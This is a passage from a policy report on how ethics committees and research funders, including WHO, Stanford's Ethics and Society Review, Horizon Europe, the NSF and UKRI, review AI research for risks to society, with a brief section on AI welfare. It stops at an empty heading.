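Committees are asked to recruit members who understand the ethics of AI, and to include a representative of patients or crowd workers (people paid to label data) when a study affects them. They could require each team to submit a risk assessment, report any bias in its data, and assess the technology's effects on fairness and the environment. Their institutions should give them more money, staff and training. Countries that do little AI health research could set up one specialist national committee or share a regional one.

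Funders could make applicants identify risks to society as well as to participants, complete training in AI research ethics before they qualify for a grant, and report the ethical problems they encountered when the project ends. WHO wants funders to write clear ethical requirements into enforceable agreements.

Governments should check that companies' internal committees, and the private committees some companies hire, exercise independent judgement. Data protection law may also need to distinguish commercial research from other research, so that companies using identifiable health data do not automatically get exemptions meant for science. WHO suggests that health ministries or international bodies consider the broadest questions, such as whether AI will erode doctors' skills.

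WHO proposes that ethics committees collect assessments of a project's effects on society, but doubts that the committees are well placed to act on them. None of its proposals is binding, and WHO calls them "considerations" and a starting point.

### AI systems as research subjects

All these proposals aim to protect people. The philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed ethics review to protect AI systems themselves. In their 2019 Aeon essay, *AIs should have the same ethical protections as animals*, they argued that if researchers might one day create an AI system that can suffer, someone should review the work beforehand, as animal care committees do for experiments on animals. They proposed committees of AI designers, scientists who study consciousness, ethicists and members of the public, who would weigh the risks to the system against the benefits of the research. They expected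 the committees to approve all the AI research being done at the time, but wanted them in place before anyone built a system whose experiences mattered morally.

Animal care committees accept that monkeys can feel pain, but an ethics committee would find it hard to tell when an AI system has become capable of experience, because scientists have no agreed test for it. Without a test, a cautious committee might restrict harmless research for years, while a sceptical one might approve anything. Basl and Schwitzgebel acknowledged that theories of consciousness disagree widely, and saw this as a reason to have experts examine the most advanced cases.

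Later work has mostly relied on voluntary action. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious in the near future, and asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Butlin and Lappas proposed *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), under which organisations would try to build conscious systems only if this would help prevent suffering and they had ways to limit the risk. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models. None of these steps created the compulsory outside review that Basl and Schwitzgebel had in mind.

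### Do committees have the expertise, time and mandate?

The main objection to using existing committees is that few of their members know much about machine learning, most have other work to do, and nobody has asked them to judge harm to society.

WHO largely accepts the first two points. Many committee members are volunteers, and review can become box-ticking when committees are overloaded. Committees often have no money to consult outside experts. Those at universities that invest heavily in AI may be better prepared than government committees in places where little AI research happens. WHO's *Evaluation of the WHO Ethics Review Committee* praised the committee's role in protecting participants but found problems with timeliness and limited resources.

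There is less evidence on expertise than the number of documents repeating it might suggest. WHO relies heavily on *Looking before we leap* for its account of committees' weaknesses, so their findings are not independent. WHO also draws on interviews with Swiss committee members, and it cites a study of committee members in sub-Saharan Africa for its claim that the gaps exist "globally". These studies report the views of people close to the system and do not test how well committees spot problems in AI proposals.

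WHO's case studies show more directly how committees work, though only on a small scale. In one, researchers planned to record the voices of 25 teenagers with depression and related disorders so that a company could look for signs of illness in the recordings. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, what would happen to the recordings and whether the company could use the results freely. WHO lists other questions it could have asked, including whether 25 participants were enough, what evidence supported the hypothesis and whether such vulnerable teenagers could give informed consent. A committee needs little knowledge of AI to ask any of these, so technical training alone might not have improved the review.

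Another committee considered a plan to predict faces from DNA, partly for forensic work, using scans and samples from 400 dead people. This committee did ask how the algorithm might be used in future, which shows that members can consider more than the people studied when their rules allow it.

Supporters of the committee approach reply that universities can fix a shortage of expertise, and the University of Oxford is trying to do so. Its central ethics committee began reviewing its procedures in 2023 and helped organise a half-day workshop for committee members and researchers in March 2024. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants generally agreed the existing system was a good basis for reviewing AI. The committee has since begun setting up a panel of specialists to advise reviewers and a register of studies that use or develop AI.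 It is considering training for members, and will use the register to judge whether projects that change quickly need repeated "rolling" reviews.

Participants in the Oxford workshop also recommended criteria for identifying risky AI research, so that full committees could spend their time on the projects that need them. They worried that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even one that only used it to turn research findings into art. However, Kerasidou and colleagues all took part in the workshop, and the changes are too new for anyone to know whether they lead to better decisions.

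National bodies can supply expertise that a single university lacks. In 2023 the Indian Council of Medical Research issued guidelines on AI that include a review procedure and a checklist for ethics committees, many of which had been unsure of their role. New Zealand's public health service has created a national group to review proposals to develop AI tools with its data or to use them in its hospitals. The group's checklist covers technical, legal and ethical questions as well as the views of patients, clinicians and Māori.

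The group considered a proposal for an algorithm to predict whether a patient would die within six months, which is a condition for assisted dying in New Zealand. The algorithm seemed feasible and potentially accurate, but the group raised problems with using it, such as who would see the prediction and whether doctors might come to depend on it without realising. Few ordinary ethics committees would have got as far as these questions. However, the group is not an ethics committee, and its power comes from controlling the health service's data and hospitals. A university that copied it would have no such control over what happens to a published model.

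Money and specialist advice could therefore do much to solve the problems of expertise and time. The lack of a mandate to consider societal harm is harder to fix. In the United States, that would require changing the Common Rule or setting up a separate committee. Oxford had more freedom to act but still found the question difficult. Participants in its workshop discussed, for example, whether committees should weigh a project's energy use, and noted that cancer researchers might find it easier to justify than artists would. They knew of no guidance on how to make such comparisons, or on whether to make them during ethics review or when the project seeks funding. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that committees within funding bodies, among others, may be better placed to judge a project's wider effects.

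## The case for making grants depend on review, and Stanford's example

A funder can ask about societal harm without waiting for the government to rewrite the Common Rule. Funders already judge proposals before paying for them, so they can add an ethics review to a procedure that applicants accept. Stanford University has done this since 2020 through its Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Applicants for certain grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must complete the review before they receive any money.

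### Why attach review to funding

Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the ESR, describe funding as a rare source of leverage over researchers in a university, because AI researchers often need a grant even if they never go before an ethics committee.

A grant application also comes early in a project. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), James Landay, HAI's associate director when the scheme began, argued that reviewers can influence research most at the outset, before ideas turn into papers and then products. Review at the application stage can still come too late. One researcher in the ESR's first year thought the panel's comments about the project's data could have improved the work, but the team had already collected that data.

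A funding condition also reaches everyone who applies, whereas checklists, drop-in sessions and ethics courses mostly attract people who already care about the subject. The Stanford Daily has described Stanford's ethics programs as largely voluntary.

Requiring researchers to write an ethics statement is not enough by itself. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites earlier studies that found AI researchers often skipped required ethics or broader impact statements, or wrote very little. Those who wrote one tended to dwell on the benefits. A funder can have someone read the statement, send it back with questions and withhold the money until the answers are good enough.

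Finally, a funding condition needs no new law. The ESR rests on an agreement between HAI and the people who run the review, so they can change the procedure each year and have done so several times. An IRB has much less freedom because federal regulations determine most of what it does. Bernstein and colleagues worry that such regulation can produce "ethical window dressing".

The weakness of this approach is that it covers only research the funder pays for. A Stanford researcher who dislikes the ESR can apply for funding elsewhere, and a company that pays for its own research never has to go through it. Bernstein and colleagues cite this freedom to apply elsewhere when they argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, though they recognise that this defence would weaken if most funders adopted similar reviews.

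### How the ESR works

The idea came from an email about a failed grant application, in which the Stanford philosopher Debra Satz remarked that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects and not to human society. In an interview published by Stanford University, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalled that he kept thinking about the comment until he turned it into a plan for tying ethics review to grants. HAI agreed to try the plan in two competitions, one for Hoffman-Yee grants, which fund large team projects, and one for small "seed" grants.

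The review has seven steps:

1. **Statement.** Applicants attach an ESR statement, usually about a page long, to their proposal. In the first part they describe the project's risks to the society it is aimed at, to groups within that society and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
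2. **Merit review.** HAI judges the proposals on their merits as usual. It sends the ESR only those it would like to fund.
3. **Reading.** At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal and its statement. One knows the general field, such as medicine or engineering, and the other brings a different perspective.
4. **Scoring.** Each panellist rates the project's ethical and social implications from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and writes comments. The researchers see the comments but not the score, which helps the panel's chairs choose projects for discussion.
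5. **Meeting.** The panel discusses the most worrying or difficult projects. The chairs and panellists then decide which projects to recommend straight away and which teams must first respond to the comments.
6. **Exchange.** Teams that must respond do so in writing, and the chairs pass the response back to the panellists who read the proposal. If emails are not settling the matter, the two sides can meet.
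7. **Recommendation.** The ESR tells HAI whether it supports funding the project, and HAI makes the final decision.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to the website of Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers' replies and any new commitments become an addendum to their original statement.

The organisers added the second part of the statement after some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Applicants must now say what they will do about it. Stanford University's later instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest covering each risk under three headings: what could go wrong, what principle would reduce the danger, and what the team commits to doing. They also list common risks with examples of good answers.

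The first panel consisted of Stanford faculty from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy, so members might have to criticise a colleague's project. To protect working relationships, the ESR keeps the first comments anonymous, and the chairs handle the correspondence after that. The panel included nobody from the communities that the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

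### A stress sensor for the workplace

One of the first seed proposals came from researchers in medicine and electrical engineering who wanted to detect stress at work without invasive devices. The project resembles the hypothetical stress detector that the Common Rule would not cover.

In its ESR statement, the team mentioned that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance. But it offered no principle or design feature for reducing that risk, and wrote only that it would take privacy and users' control seriously.

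The panel asked the team to specify the design features it would use, and one panellist pointed to earlier work in which researchers had committed to telling participants their own stress levels. The team met the chair responsible for the proposal and then replied in writing, mostly about how it would protect data. It still did not explain what it would do during the research to limit the risks once somebody commercialised the technology. Eventually, the team promised to explain the privacy-preserving parts of its design, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this appropriate to the level of risk and recommended the grant.

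This result is modest because, although other engineers may copy a privacy feature that a Stanford paper recommends, an employer who wants to monitor staff can buy a version without it. The ESR's later instructions give a stronger example for this kind of project. The sensing software runs on the user's own device and keeps all the data there. The instructions also suggest that researchers promote the design in papers and talks. A company could still build something else, but it could not simply take over the Stanford system and read everyone's results.

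### Tutors, satellites and buildings

The panel obtained more specific commitments from six professors who were using one of the large grants to develop AI tutoring systems and planned to test them online and in schools. In their statement, they had said the tools would help teachers have more impact and replace them only where no human teacher was available.

The panellists asked how the design would make the system more useful as an aid than as a replacement. They also asked whose data would train it and how the team would recruit a diverse group of students. They warned that if the software learned to maximise the number of students who stayed engaged, it might focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor.

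On jobs, the team cited research that ranked teaching among the occupations AI was least likely to displace, and committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. A team member who specialised in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the system worked for different groups. On the dropout problem, the researchers said that solving it was one of the project's aims and promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers. Someone could later check whether the software was designed for use with a teacher present, but it would be harder to judge whether the consultation had made any difference.

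Some projects passed with less scrutiny. A team developing AI to interpret satellite and other remote-sensing data for environmental work acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. It promised to concentrate on sustainability. The panellists pointed out that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would find other datasets more attractive, but they cleared the project without asking for a reply.

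Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, publicly described the review of her team's proposal for buildings that would sense how their occupants were feeling and adapt to them. The reviewers worried that an employer might use the sensors to watch staff or to pursue productivity alone, and Billington said the team had not thoroughly considered misuse by a building's future occupants. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers then considered new ways of combining and anonymising the data, and expanded their work on how people want the data used.

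### The first-year evaluation

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel asked the teams behind all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, and three of the seed projects went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues stress that this meant the panel thought the plans for dealing with the risks were adequate, not that the projects were free of risk.

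They then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects and received replies from 23 projects. Of those who replied, 58% felt that the ESR had influenced the design of their research. The figure was 67% among those whom the panel had asked to respond, but there were at most ten such projects. The journal version of the study, by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77% for the overall figure, which is wide because there were so few replies.

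Every respondent was willing to submit a project to the ESR again. All the researchers who had to respond to the panel said they would submit again voluntarily, but 37% of those who did not have to respond would do so only if required. This supports making review compulsory, since a voluntary scheme might have lost more than a third of a group that had no serious complaint about the process.

Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects give a better idea of what "influence" meant. Four of the 16 could name a specific change they had made. One had changed the project's main research question, and another had changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five reported no change, and the last was the researcher who had already collected the data. The share who could name a change, 25%,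 was well below the 58% in the survey, although some of the others may have made changes later.

Several researchers said that having to write for a panel made them think harder. One engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to be "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms". In the survey, 73% agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. The researchers may have valued the ESR partly because it protected their reputations, which is a useful incentive but not the same as protecting the public.

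Two of the paper's authors classified the risks in the statements and in the panel's comments, which gives evidence of the panel's contribution that does not depend on researchers' opinions. Their classifications agreed closely. Panellists raised at least one new risk on 26 of the 35 seed proposals. The table shows on how many proposals the researchers and the panellists each raised the most common types of risk.

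| Risk | In researchers' statements | In panellists' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Use of the technology for harmful purposes | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panellists added most on harm to particular groups. They had less reason to comment on unrepresentative data because half the researchers had already raised it. But the panel was much better at finding problems than solving them. It suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for only six proposals and a possible collaborator for two.

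One medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped in deciding how important a particular concern was, or whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. Others asked for more examples, a training module or more specific questions in place of a nearly blank page. The organisers responded by adding common risks and sample commitments to the instructions, though they had the impression that many who asked for more guidance had not spent time on the material already available.

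The panel found a new risk in 26 proposals, 18 of which came from teams that did not have to reply. These were presumably less serious cases. Still, on about half of all the seed projects, the panel identified a risk the researchers had missed and let them decide what to do about it.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. The figures on influence are self-reported. The survey and interviews took place after the review, so there is no baseline of what participants thought or did beforehand. The analysis was exploratory and did not test a hypothesis chosen in advance. A few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

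The study also had no control group of similar projects without an ESR, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The people who ran the scheme evaluated their own work, although they brought in outside interviewers and withheld the raw data from a co-author who, as a dean, supervised some of the participants. Most importantly, the study did not follow any technology into use. It provides reasonable evidence that a short review can make academics think about societal harm and sometimes change their plans, but no evidence on whether those changes protected anyone.

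### Overlap with the IRB

One researcher who went through several rounds felt that the later ones were "busy work" because the questions were not going to change the research design. The researcher also saw no difference between the ESR and the IRB except that the ESR came at a different stage.

The complaint had some basis. Fourteen of the 35 statements covered matters that belong to an IRB, such as how to stop an assistive robot from injuring people during laboratory tests. The panel sometimes added to the confusion by asking about consent or data security when the researchers had rightly left those topics out.

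The organisers have since told applicants not to discuss anything that the IRB would cover. The IRB deals with harm during the research, and the ESR deals with harm after it. For example, the IRB considers participants' privacy and payments, while the ESR considers the privacy of people who later use the product and the technology's effect on wages. Some duplication is probably still unavoidable, because a design choice such as storing data on the user's device affects both participants and later users.

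Not everyone found the process bureaucratic. When panellists asked an earth scientist how a sea-level project would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, the researcher explained that living close to an ice sheet does not necessarily mean a greater change in sea level. The panel accepted this, and the researcher was grateful to be dealing with "real people" who did not insist on having something to put on a form.

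### Should the panel be able to reject a project?

The ESR can recommend against funding, but its organisers treat this as a last resort after repeated discussion has failed. If the researchers and the panel cannot agree, the case goes to HAI's executive leadership. The political scientist Margaret Levi, one of the founders, said that the ESR raises questions but leaves the final decisions to the researcher.

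Researchers were surprisingly willing to let the panel reject proposals. In the survey, nobody moderately or strongly disagreed with letting it reject an especially problematic one. Eleven interviewees supported the idea to some degree, but five of them strongly urged the ESR to put discussion first. They thought a team should face rejection only after a set point, and only if it had been unwilling to engage with the panel's advice. An earth scientist welcomed having experts decide, saying that investigators are often not qualified to do so themselves.

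The doubters were mostly engineers. One feared that a proposal's score would mix scientific merit with benefit to society. Another argued that a troubling possible outcome can be a reason to study a technology, since somebody will probably develop it anyway. A third would let the panel stop a project that was clearly harming people, but not one that only might harm them. That standard would exclude most of what the ESR considers, because the panel reviews projects before they start and looks mainly at what may happen after they end.

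A medical researcher objected that power should come with responsibility. An IRB that approved too many harmful experiments would be in serious trouble, but the ESR would face no comparable consequences if a project it had cleared went wrong. On this view, the ESR should not decide who gets money unless it will accept the blame for its mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the ESR will miss things, and propose that it might then publish a short acknowledgement and consider how to do better.

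The panel was also divided, and at least one member wanted to veto several first-year projects that later received support. The organisers worry that researchers may come to resent the review if they press too hard, and that it may become a way of making research look ethical if they press too little. The panel has supported every proposal, so it has not yet shown that it would stop a bad one, although researchers may have improved their plans because they knew it could delay their funding.

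### The record up to 2024

On 15 November 2024, scholars from the ESR and Stanford HAI (2024) wrote to the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of research, which had asked for advice on research ethics. They reported that the scheme had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, and urged the foundation to ask its own applicants about possible harm.

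The staff classify the risks in every proposal and in the panellists' comments. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. Loss of privacy came up in 45%, errors by the AI system in 34%, failure to involve affected communities in 26% and mistakes by users in 23%.

One project, for example, aimed to build a tool for diagnosing certain cancers. The researchers and panellists considered whether insurers might use it to refuse claims. The panellists also worried that the tool would work less well for groups that already receive worse cancer care. Another team planned to use a language model to help teachers adapt lessons to individual students, and considered how to avoid disadvantaging teachers with little technical experience.

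These percentages measure how often somebody mentioned a risk, and are weak evidence of how likely or serious it was. The form itself may also have affected them, because by 2024 applicants were working from a template that prompted them to consider common problems, and a researcher who reads a list of risks will probably mention several. Even so, deliberate misuse came up in about three fifths of projects, which is notable at an institute whose stated purpose is to develop AI for human benefit.

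### The toxicity-prediction tool

The ESR has reviewed a project similar to the 2022 experiment in which researchers used drug-screening software to find poisons. A Stanford team wanted to develop an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While reading the examples in the ESR's instructions, the team realised that someone could use the same tool to design toxic chemicals. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to set up a way to monitor its use.

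The panel thought the tool would be very attractive to malicious users and encouraged the team to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help.

The ESR had no ready answer to the problem of misuse either. In Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), the bioethicist David Magnus recalled that researchers had been asking how to prevent misuse of their technology but "had no idea of what to do". To address this, scientists, ethicists and lawyers from Stanford and elsewhere published a framework in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024. It covers AI for discovering drugs and chemicals, artificial medical data, and sensors that monitor patients in the background.

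The group recommends building protections into the models, such as restrictions on who can use them, and checking the underlying data for bias. It also recommends that researchers keep reassessing the risks and consulting others as the work proceeds. It suggests procedures for stopping a project, or a particular user, when the risks outweigh the benefits. HAI can now give this advice to other projects that raise the same problem.

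This is probably the best example of what a funding condition can achieve. Having to write a statement made the researchers notice a danger that no existing American review would have raised, and the panel persuaded them to take it more seriously. The case also shows that reviewers can identify a risk well before anyone knows how to control it. More than two years passed between the published poison experiment and the framework, and a panel with one or two weeks for its review cannot wait for such research.

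### The ESR in 2026

Stanford HAI still requires an ethics and society review (ESR) for its seed grants. Its call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, closed on 18 August 2026 and offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Applicants had to use the third page of their proposal for an ESR statement, and all proposals were to undergo a scientific review as well as the ESR. The 2025 call set out the same two reviews.

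The 2026 call lists the ESR's recommendations among the criteria for choosing winners, alongside novelty, intellectual merit and the team's ability. In the first year, the panel saw only proposals that HAI already wanted to fund, and its main job was to improve them. If HAI now weighs the panel's advice when comparing proposals, the engineer had reason to fear that merit and social benefit would end up in a single score. HAI does not say how much weight it gives the advice.

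It is less clear whether the large grants still require ethics review. An earlier call, Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*, said that full proposals would undergo one. The main page of Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* does not list ethics review among its selection criteria, though it refers applicants elsewhere for the full requirements. In November 2026, Stanford HAI announced that seven teams had won a total of $3.5 million in that round. The large grants matter because the panel questioned all six it reviewed in the first year, compared with fewer than a third of the seed proposals.

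There is also little public information on whether researchers keep their promises. Once HAI has paid the grant, the ESR loses most of its leverage. Bernstein and colleagues planned to use researchers' annual grant reports to check whether a project had changed in ways that called for another discussion. In its 2026 seed call, HAI asks winners for a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not ask them to account for the commitments in their ESR statement. Adding that question would take little effort, and the answers would show how many promised safeguards researchers had built.

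Stanford does not appear to have published another formal evaluation since the first year. The ESR's website still cites the original survey of seed-grant researchers, although the scheme has since reviewed about four times as many proposals.

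## Other funders that review AI proposals before paying

The European Union requires ethics review on a much larger scale than Stanford does, through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. By January 2026, the programme had selected 21,329 of nearly 149,000 eligible proposals for funding, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes report on Research and Technological Development Activities in 2025* (2026). The programme covers all fields, but applicants whose projects involve AI must answer extra questions, including one about harm to society.

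The review is based on Article 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the law that created the programme. The article requires applicants to detail "all the foreseeable ethics issues" in a project's objective, conduct and likely impact, as quoted in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a European Commission presentation (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026). An American IRB, by contrast, may not count the long-range effects of new knowledge as a risk.

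### What applicants must disclose about AI

Applicants to Horizon Europe first fill in a table of yes-or-no questions in categories such as human participants, personal data, animals and AI. If they answer "yes" to any question, they must write a self-assessment. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the self-assessment has two sections of up to 5,000 characters each, and applicants can add details in an annex.

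AI became a separate category only with Horizon Europe. The questions appear in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021):

- Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? If so, applicants must explain what users will learn about the system's abilities and limits, how the team will avoid bias and protect people's rights, and what the ethical risks are.
- Could the system stigmatise people or discriminate against them?
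- Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making, for example about health or politics? Applicants must then explain how people will keep meaningful control.
- Could it harm society or the environment "either through intended applications or plausible alternative uses"? The examples include effects on democracy, the media, jobs and education, as well as mass surveillance.
- Does it raise any other concern, such as covert or addictive AI?

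The question about society goes beyond protecting participants. Applicants who answer "yes" must justify the need for the technology, assess the risks, and describe how they will reduce them both during the research and once the system is in use. In serious or complex cases they also need an algorithmic or human rights impact assessment. The wording covers ordinary use as well as misuse, so it would apply to face-recognition software that leads the police to arrest the wrong person.

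A team applying to Horizon Europe to train a stress detector on public video clips would have to declare its use of AI and personal data, and explain how an employer or police force might use the results. It might also face a full assessment, because Fernandez-Ranada lists web-crawling and the systematic monitoring of individuals as examples of serious or complex issues.

A security screening, separate from the ethics review, covers results that could help criminals, terrorists or makers of chemical and biological weapons. It would therefore be the main check on software that can design poisons. The ethics reviewers consider other misuse, such as surveillance technology that could restrict civil liberties.

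Rules also differ between EU programmes. The Commission tells all applicants with AI projects to evaluate possible harm to society, but it asks only Horizon Europe applicants a specific question about it. Applicants to the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, must instead explain how people will keep control of AI in a weapon and whether the weapon can tell targets from non-targets. The fund's rules prohibit developing lethal autonomous weapons that could strike people without meaningful human control.

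Applicants in 2026 were still using the July 2021 version of the guidance, which predates ChatGPT and describes the EU's AI Act as awaiting adoption. The Act has since become law, with an exemption for research.

### Screening and full assessment

Independent ethics experts screen proposals that did well enough in the scientific evaluation to reach the main or reserve list for funding. By then, scientific reviewers have judged whether any proposed AI system is technically robust (for example, accurate, secure and reliable). The ethics experts take that judgement into account, according to Karatzas (2022), another presentation on the procedure.

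The experts examine the whole proposal as well as the applicant's answers. They can clear it, clear it on conditions, or send it for a full assessment if it raises serious or complex issues. According to European Commission slides from July 2022, the grounds for calling an issue serious or complex include a risk of significant harm to "the public" and grave doubt that the researchers or their institution can control the risks.

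At least four outside experts carry out the full assessment. They can clear the project, ask for more information or impose requirements, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. If they cannot find suitable requirements, they can call for a second assessment. Reviewers can declare a proposal ethically unacceptable only after this second assessment. The EU cannot fund a proposal they reject this way, but such refusals are very rare.

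Ethics review can take months. The European Research Council's *Timeframe Proof of Concept 2025 Ethics review* gives the timetable for its Proof of Concept grants, which help researchers put earlier results to practical use. For the first application deadline, pre-screening was due in mid-June 2025, the screening panel in mid-July and the assessment panel in early October.

### Binding commitments and later checks

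The applicant's self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so a promise in it can become a legal obligation. The agreement also includes the experts' requirements, which often call for the team to deliver documents by a set date. Researchers must report any substantial new ethics issue that arises during the work.

The Commission can check compliance while a project is running. Under Horizon 2020, the EU programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, an audit that found a breach of ethical principles could lead to changes in the agreement, a smaller grant or the end of funding (Gardner, Smith and colleagues, *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*, 2021).

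Such checks may be rare, however. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) studied the EU's grants for research training and mobility under Horizon 2020. Experts asked for an additional ethics check during the project in only a very small share of the proposals they screened.

### How often experts imposed conditions

The best figures also come from Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 8,482 proposals that the European Research Council and two Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes selected for funding between 2016 and 2019. Experts imposed conditions on 4,936 of them, or 58%. The other 42% either raised no ethics issues or dealt with them adequately. The count excludes the Marie Skłodowska-Curie projects that the Commission sent for full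 assessment.

In the proposals that received conditions, applicants had declared about 8,000 ethics issues and the experts found about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, the group that includes computing, where the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants had declared. The experts set an average of more than six requirements per proposal. About 9% of the projects had to appoint an independent ethics adviser, and 1% an advisory board.

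Like Stanford's figures, these support having someone other than the applicant look for risks. But they are weak evidence that the experts were finding harm to society. Experts and applicants differed most on work in countries outside the EU and on environment, health and safety. A missing document about a foreign partner could count as an issue, just as a dangerous technology could.

De Waele and colleagues report that 14,725 of the 79,670 Marie Curie proposals submitted over seven years went to ethics screening. Experts flagged potential misuse of results 195 times and the protection of personal data 6,748 times. Many projects in these schemes had little potential for misuse, so the experts did not necessarily overlook it. De Waele and colleagues thought data protection was using up the reviewers' efforts and might be causing "overkills" in requirements, so they suggested taking most of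 it out of the ethics review.

Funders also differed in when researchers had to meet their requirements. In the two Marie Curie schemes, more than 99% of requirements were due after the grant agreement, compared with 26% for the European Research Council. Researchers are more likely to take a condition seriously if they must meet it before they receive the money.

All these figures predate the AI questions. There seem to be no published counts of how many AI projects Horizon Europe's experts have screened, or how often they imposed conditions because of possible harm to society, so it is hard to know whether the wider questions have changed what reviewers do.

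### The EU programme after 2027

On 16 July 2025 the European Commission published its plan for the next Horizon Europe, which would run from 2028 to 2034. The *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025) would repeal the 2021 regulation, including the article that the current ethics review is based on. The review's future therefore depends on the text that the EU's governments and parliament agree on.

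The European Commission has proposed a budget of €175 billion. Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, expected two more years of extensive negotiations, according to the council's *Annual Report on the ERC activities and achievements in 2025* (2026).

Eurostars, an international funding programme for innovative small companies, requires applicants to assess the ethics of their own projects. Eureka's guide for applicants, *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), lists AI, misuse and environmental impact among the common issues, and the commitments that applicants make can become binding. Funding conditions like this can reach companies, but only those that want public money. The Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* for its 2026 IMPULZ grants follows the Horizon Europe form and includes a question on AI and human rights.

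### The National Science Foundation

In the United States, Congress has tried to make the National Science Foundation (NSF) consider societal harm in its ordinary grant review. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs the agency to incorporate ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its merit review, according to *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) by UIDP, a membership organisation of universities and companies.

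In August 2024 the NSF asked the public how its merit review should take the risks of research into account, with responses due by 15 November. It asked which research might cause significant harm, how to weigh risks against benefits, and what difficulties a change to merit review might create.

Every NSF proposal must include a statement on the project's "broader impacts", in which researchers describe how their work could benefit society. The scholars from the ESR and Stanford HAI recommended that researchers also use the statement to describe how their work could cause harm. This would correct an imbalance much like the one in the Common Rule.

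The group also proposed three questions for reviewers:

- How might the project harm society?
- Does the plan include a way to assess its success and evaluate potential harms?
- How well qualified are the researchers or their institution to assess and reduce the project's effects on society?

The NSF could add one or two people to its existing review panels to answer the ethics questions, ideally people who understand both the technology and the part of society it might affect. The Stanford group thought this would take less time than setting up a separate system, but acknowledged that any new requirement would demand more time and expertise.

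One example in its reply shows why someone should read the statements critically. Researchers building an AI tool to support doctors' decisions might promise that it will be "augmenting, not replacing" the doctors' judgement. A panel could ask what in the design would stop busy doctors from accepting the tool's advice without question, and what would happen to patients with complicated conditions if they did.

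The group advised against focusing on particular technologies, because the same technology can raise different problems in a hospital and a school. This approach suits AI better than the old American approach of listing dangerous germs. But it leaves the NSF without a simple way to identify proposals that need extra attention, so the agency would have to question every applicant or rely on its staff's judgement.

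UIDP supported the aim but warned that some institutions already struggle to write competitive proposals that comply with all the rules. It also expected the change to affect the direction of some research, especially where the ethical problems are difficult.

### UK Research and Innovation

Reviewers at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) already have some of the power that Stanford's scholars wanted NSF reviewers to have. According to UIDP, UKRI's peer reviewers and panel members consider whether a proposal deals adequately with the ethical issues it may raise, and their disagreement with the project's approach can be grounds for rejecting it. UKRI also funds only organisations whose procedures comply with its policy on research integrity.

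Including ethics in peer review means that proposals don't have to wait for a separate ethics review. But reviewers chosen for their scientific knowledge may know little about how a technology affects society, and nothing in UIDP's account suggests that UKRI gives them specific questions about AI. How closely a proposal is checked for societal harm may therefore depend a good deal on who reviews it.

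### The proposed "Trustworthy AI Statement"

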